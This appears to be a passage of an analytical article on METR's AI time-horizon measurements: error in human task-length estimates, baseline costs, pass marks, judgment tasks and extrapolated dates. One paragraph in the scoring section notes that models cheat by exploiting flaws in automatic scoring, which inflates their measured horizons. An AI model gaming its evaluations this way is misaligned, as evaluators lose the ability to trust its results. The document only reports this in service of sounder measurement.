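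Three baselines can reveal only a large error of this kind. In Barry's earlier check, 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the times people later took. If TH2's estimates are equally accurate, the average of three such comparisons is uncertain by a factor of 4^(1/√3), or about 2.2. The listed lengths could therefore all be twice the true ones without the three baselines clearly showing it.

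An error of that size would change the estimated trend. At METR's new rate, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year. If the model at the start of the year was measured correctly on TH1.1 and the one at the end was measured on TH2, with task lengths 2.2 times too long, the error would account for 1.1 of those doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 5.5 months, which is outside METR's interval. If the task lengths were too short by the same factor, the true doubling time would be 2.7 months.

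METR's update has an appendix of diagnostics for its time-horizon fits. Nguyen and Fithian recommended plotting AI difficulty against human time, which can expose a shared error where two suites have tasks of the same listed length. If 20-hour tasks from one suite were consistently easier for AI than 20-hour tasks from the other, METR would know that either the actual lengths or the kinds of task differed. This check is impossible above 30 hours because TH1.1 has no tasks that long.

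### The price of one human baseline

Timing more people would be the most direct remedy. At $200–350 an hour, a single 200-hour attempt costs $40,000–70,000.

| Attempts of 200 hours | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person on one task | 5 weeks | $40,000–70,000 |
| Four people on one task | 20 weeks | $160,000–280,000 |
| One person on each of five tasks | 25 weeks | $200,000–350,000 |
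| One person on each of 31 tasks | about 3 years | $1.2–2.2 million |

It takes at least five tasks to establish a success rate above 50%, and TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

By Barry's figures, timing one person on a task also reduces the likely error in its estimated length only from a factor of four to a factor of three. Timing four people would reduce it to a factor of about 1.7, at a cost of up to $280,000. An evaluator with that much money might learn more by building additional tasks and estimating their lengths, provided that it times enough people across the suite to catch an error shared by the estimates.

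The budget is hard to predict because people work at such different speeds. If a task's true length is 200 hours, one person might finish in 67 hours and another in 600. The faster attempt would cost about $13,000 at the lowest hourly rate, and the slower one about $210,000 at the highest. METR wouldn't know which kind of attempt it was paying for until near the end.

Some attempts would produce no completion time. If half the people fail, as often happened with long tasks in the original study, and those who fail use all 200 hours, each usable time costs $80,000–140,000. METR's January note on limitations mentions survival analysis as a way to use the failures. A failed attempt of 100 hours would then count as evidence that the task takes more than 100 hours, so some of the $20,000–35,000 spent on it would not be wasted, unless the person gave up for a reason unrelated to the task.

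More money does not solve the shortage of people either. A baseliner needs all the skills the task requires and five weeks free from other work, and could attempt at most ten such tasks a year. METR says in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its earlier baseliners. METR most wants to compare AI with these engineers, but they already have demanding jobs.

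Unfamiliarity with a system also inflates human baselines less on longer tasks. Newcomers took many times as long as METR's own staff on short repairs, but a five-week project gives them time to learn the system. If learning it takes 20 hours, a task that takes a newcomer 25 hours would take an insider five, and one that takes a newcomer 200 hours would take an insider 180. The ratio between their times falls from 5 to about 1.1, so a 200-hour task might be closer to real work at a company than a short one.

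### Scoring five weeks of work

A program can easily check whether a model found the right number, but a program that checks a large piece of software is much harder to write, because quite different results may be acceptable. The task's designer can solve this by specifying exactly what the software must do, but models are especially good at precisely specified work, such as the browser and the C compiler that Cotra had cited.

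Requiring an automatic score therefore favors long tasks of the kind on which agents have long time horizons. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted that METR's capability evaluations team might struggle to create new software tasks that were similar to the old ones and long enough to measure agents' true time horizons. METR was able to build longer tasks for TH2, but it is less clear whether they resemble those in TH1.1 closely enough for a single trend line, since the update also added more open-ended tasks.

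The pass mark also matters more for long tasks. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. The model succeeds 54% of the time if a pass requires all 20, and 88% of the time if a pass allows one miss. Allowing the miss raises the odds of success about sixfold. With a slope of 0.84, the same increase in odds at every task length would make the time horizon almost nine times as long. A short task with one correct answer leaves much less room for choosing the pass mark.

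Cheating also produces false successes, and a longer task gives a model more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. If a model honestly completes 40% of tasks of some length and cheats to pass a fifth of the rest, its recorded success rate is 52%. If cheating raised the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, the model's measured time horizon would be about 1.8 times as long, assuming the same slope. To avoid this, someone has to read the record of what the model did, which can be very long for a five-week task.

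Week-long tasks are scarce outside METR too. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview three AI research tasks of more than 40 hours. That is enough to illustrate what a model can do, but far too few to measure how its success rate changes as tasks lengthen from one week of work to five.

### Long projects made of short parts

Many projects that take one person 200 hours consist largely of parts that several people could do at once. METR tries to avoid such projects because a time horizon is meant to measure serial work. Whether the work is serial or parallel can greatly change how hard a project is for AI.

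On METR's curve, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.84 has a 21% chance of completing a 200-hour task. Suppose the task consists of ten separate 20-hour parts, all of which must work. The model succeeds on each part about 64% of the time, so if the results are independent, it completes all ten only 1% of the time. But if it can test each part separately and try it up to four times, its chance of success on each part rises to 98%, and its chance of completing the whole task rises to about 85%.

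Real attempts at the same problem tend to have similar results, so retries would help less than this. Even so, an evaluator can't predict much about the outcome from the project's length without also knowing how well the parts separate and whether the model can check them. METR could time people more cheaply by paying different experts to do different parts of a task and adding up their hours, but a task that divides so neatly is a poor example of 200 hours of serial work.

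### Tasks that need judgment

Two of METR's new tasks have no automatic score. In one, models design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's researchers rate the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments.

METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but the designs' ratings had improved. According to Newsroom America, which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments.

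These results bear on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the model's work and reward success. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Time horizons based on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while models improve more slowly at the decisions a research project depends on.

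Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

METR cannot easily convert its ratings into a time horizon. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is evidence of improvement, but the labels do not measure how large the improvement was. A forecaster cannot use them to determine whether the next year will bring designs as good as an experienced researcher's or only slightly better than current ones.

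A pass mark would turn the ratings into successes and failures, but the result would depend heavily on where the raters set it. If the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve centered on the pass mark, half of them pass. If stricter raters raise the mark by half a standard deviation, only 31% pass. With a slope of 0.84, the same fall in the odds of passing at every task length would divide the time horizon by 2.6. Raters may also become stricter or more lenient from one year to the next. METR could check for this by mixing old designs, new designs and human ones and hiding their origin from the raters.

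There are also few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, told MIT Technology Review, in a remark Faisal quotes, that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. For now, the judgment tasks are useful examples of work on which models do worse than their time horizons might suggest, but METR cannot draw a second trend line from them.

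### Months, years and 99% reliability

In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, argued that a time horizon of months or years is poorly defined because work on that scale normally involves collaboration. The measure assumes that a task takes one skilled person a definite amount of time. A programmer, a statistician and a hardware engineer might complete a project together in four months, which is 12 person-months of work. One person working alone might need two years, having to learn two other professions first, and might never finish. The project therefore has no obvious length on METR's scale.

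TH2's longest tasks have reached the beginning of this range, since 200 hours is slightly longer than a working month (167 hours). Evaluators can still find tasks of this length that one person would normally do alone. Year-long tasks of that kind will be harder to find, and a suite limited to them would leave out most of the work that companies do over a year.

The 50% standard also becomes questionable, because people fail more often as projects get longer too. If experts complete 40% of five-week projects and a model completes 45%, the model is more reliable than the experts, but its time horizon is still shorter than five weeks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore favors comparing models with the reliability of people at each length. METR would then have to count failed human attempts and find out which ones failed for lack of ability.

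Time horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to measure. METR warns in its note that a 50% time horizon does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, particularly when reliability is critical or the result is hard to verify. For such work, a company might want to know the 99% time horizon, but the fitted curve cannot give a reliable estimate because the result depends heavily on the slope. A model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% time horizon of about one minute if its slope were 0.6, ten minutes if it were 0.84, and an hour and a half if it were 1.4.

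Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon directly would take hundreds of tasks in each band of task lengths. As in the earlier calculation for lower bounds, a model with a 99% success rate would complete n unrelated tasks without a failure with probability 0.99^n. That probability falls below 5% when n reaches 299. An evaluator would therefore need 299 successes in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, and a single failure would increase the number of tasks required.

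Getting one human baseline for each 200-hour task would take about 30 working years in total and cost $12–21 million. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. In TH1, at least 4% of the tasks were broken or ambiguous. If a model can't pass those tasks, even a perfect model could score at most 96% on a suite with the same share of them.

### When models will reach the end of TH2

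Kinniment and colleagues used a simple extrapolation to project that models would reach the length of TH2's longest tasks in July 2027. That is eight months after the update, or 2.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. This implies that the trend line was at about 43 hours in November 2026, which agrees with the reports of about a working week.

However, METR's suites stop giving reliable estimates before models' time horizons reach the length of the longest task. If TH2 becomes unreliable at the same fraction of its maximum length as TH1.1 did (16 hours out of 30), its limit will be about 107 hours. The table starts from a horizon of 43 hours in November 2026 and gives the dates when it would reach 107 and 200 hours, using METR's central doubling time and each end of its interval.

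| Doubling time | Trend reaches 107 hours | Trend reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | February 2027 | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | June 2027 | October 2027 |

The 107-hour figure is only a rough guide, because the true limit depends on how many tasks METR has at each length. The starting point is also uncertain. If the real time horizon in November was half the estimate, every date in the middle row would be 3.6 months later. Even with the slower doubling time and the shorter starting horizon, the trend would reach 200 hours by March 2028.

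These dates are much earlier than METR expected when it introduced the method. The new trend line reaches one working month (167 hours) in June 2027, whereas METR originally projected late 2028 to early 2031.

At the central doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite that lasted one year longer than TH2 would need tasks ten times as long. A 2,000-hour task would take a person a full working year, and one attempt would cost $400,000–700,000. During that year, the time horizon would grow tenfold again. This problem begins with tasks of about 600 hours, which take one person as long to attempt as the time horizon takes to double.
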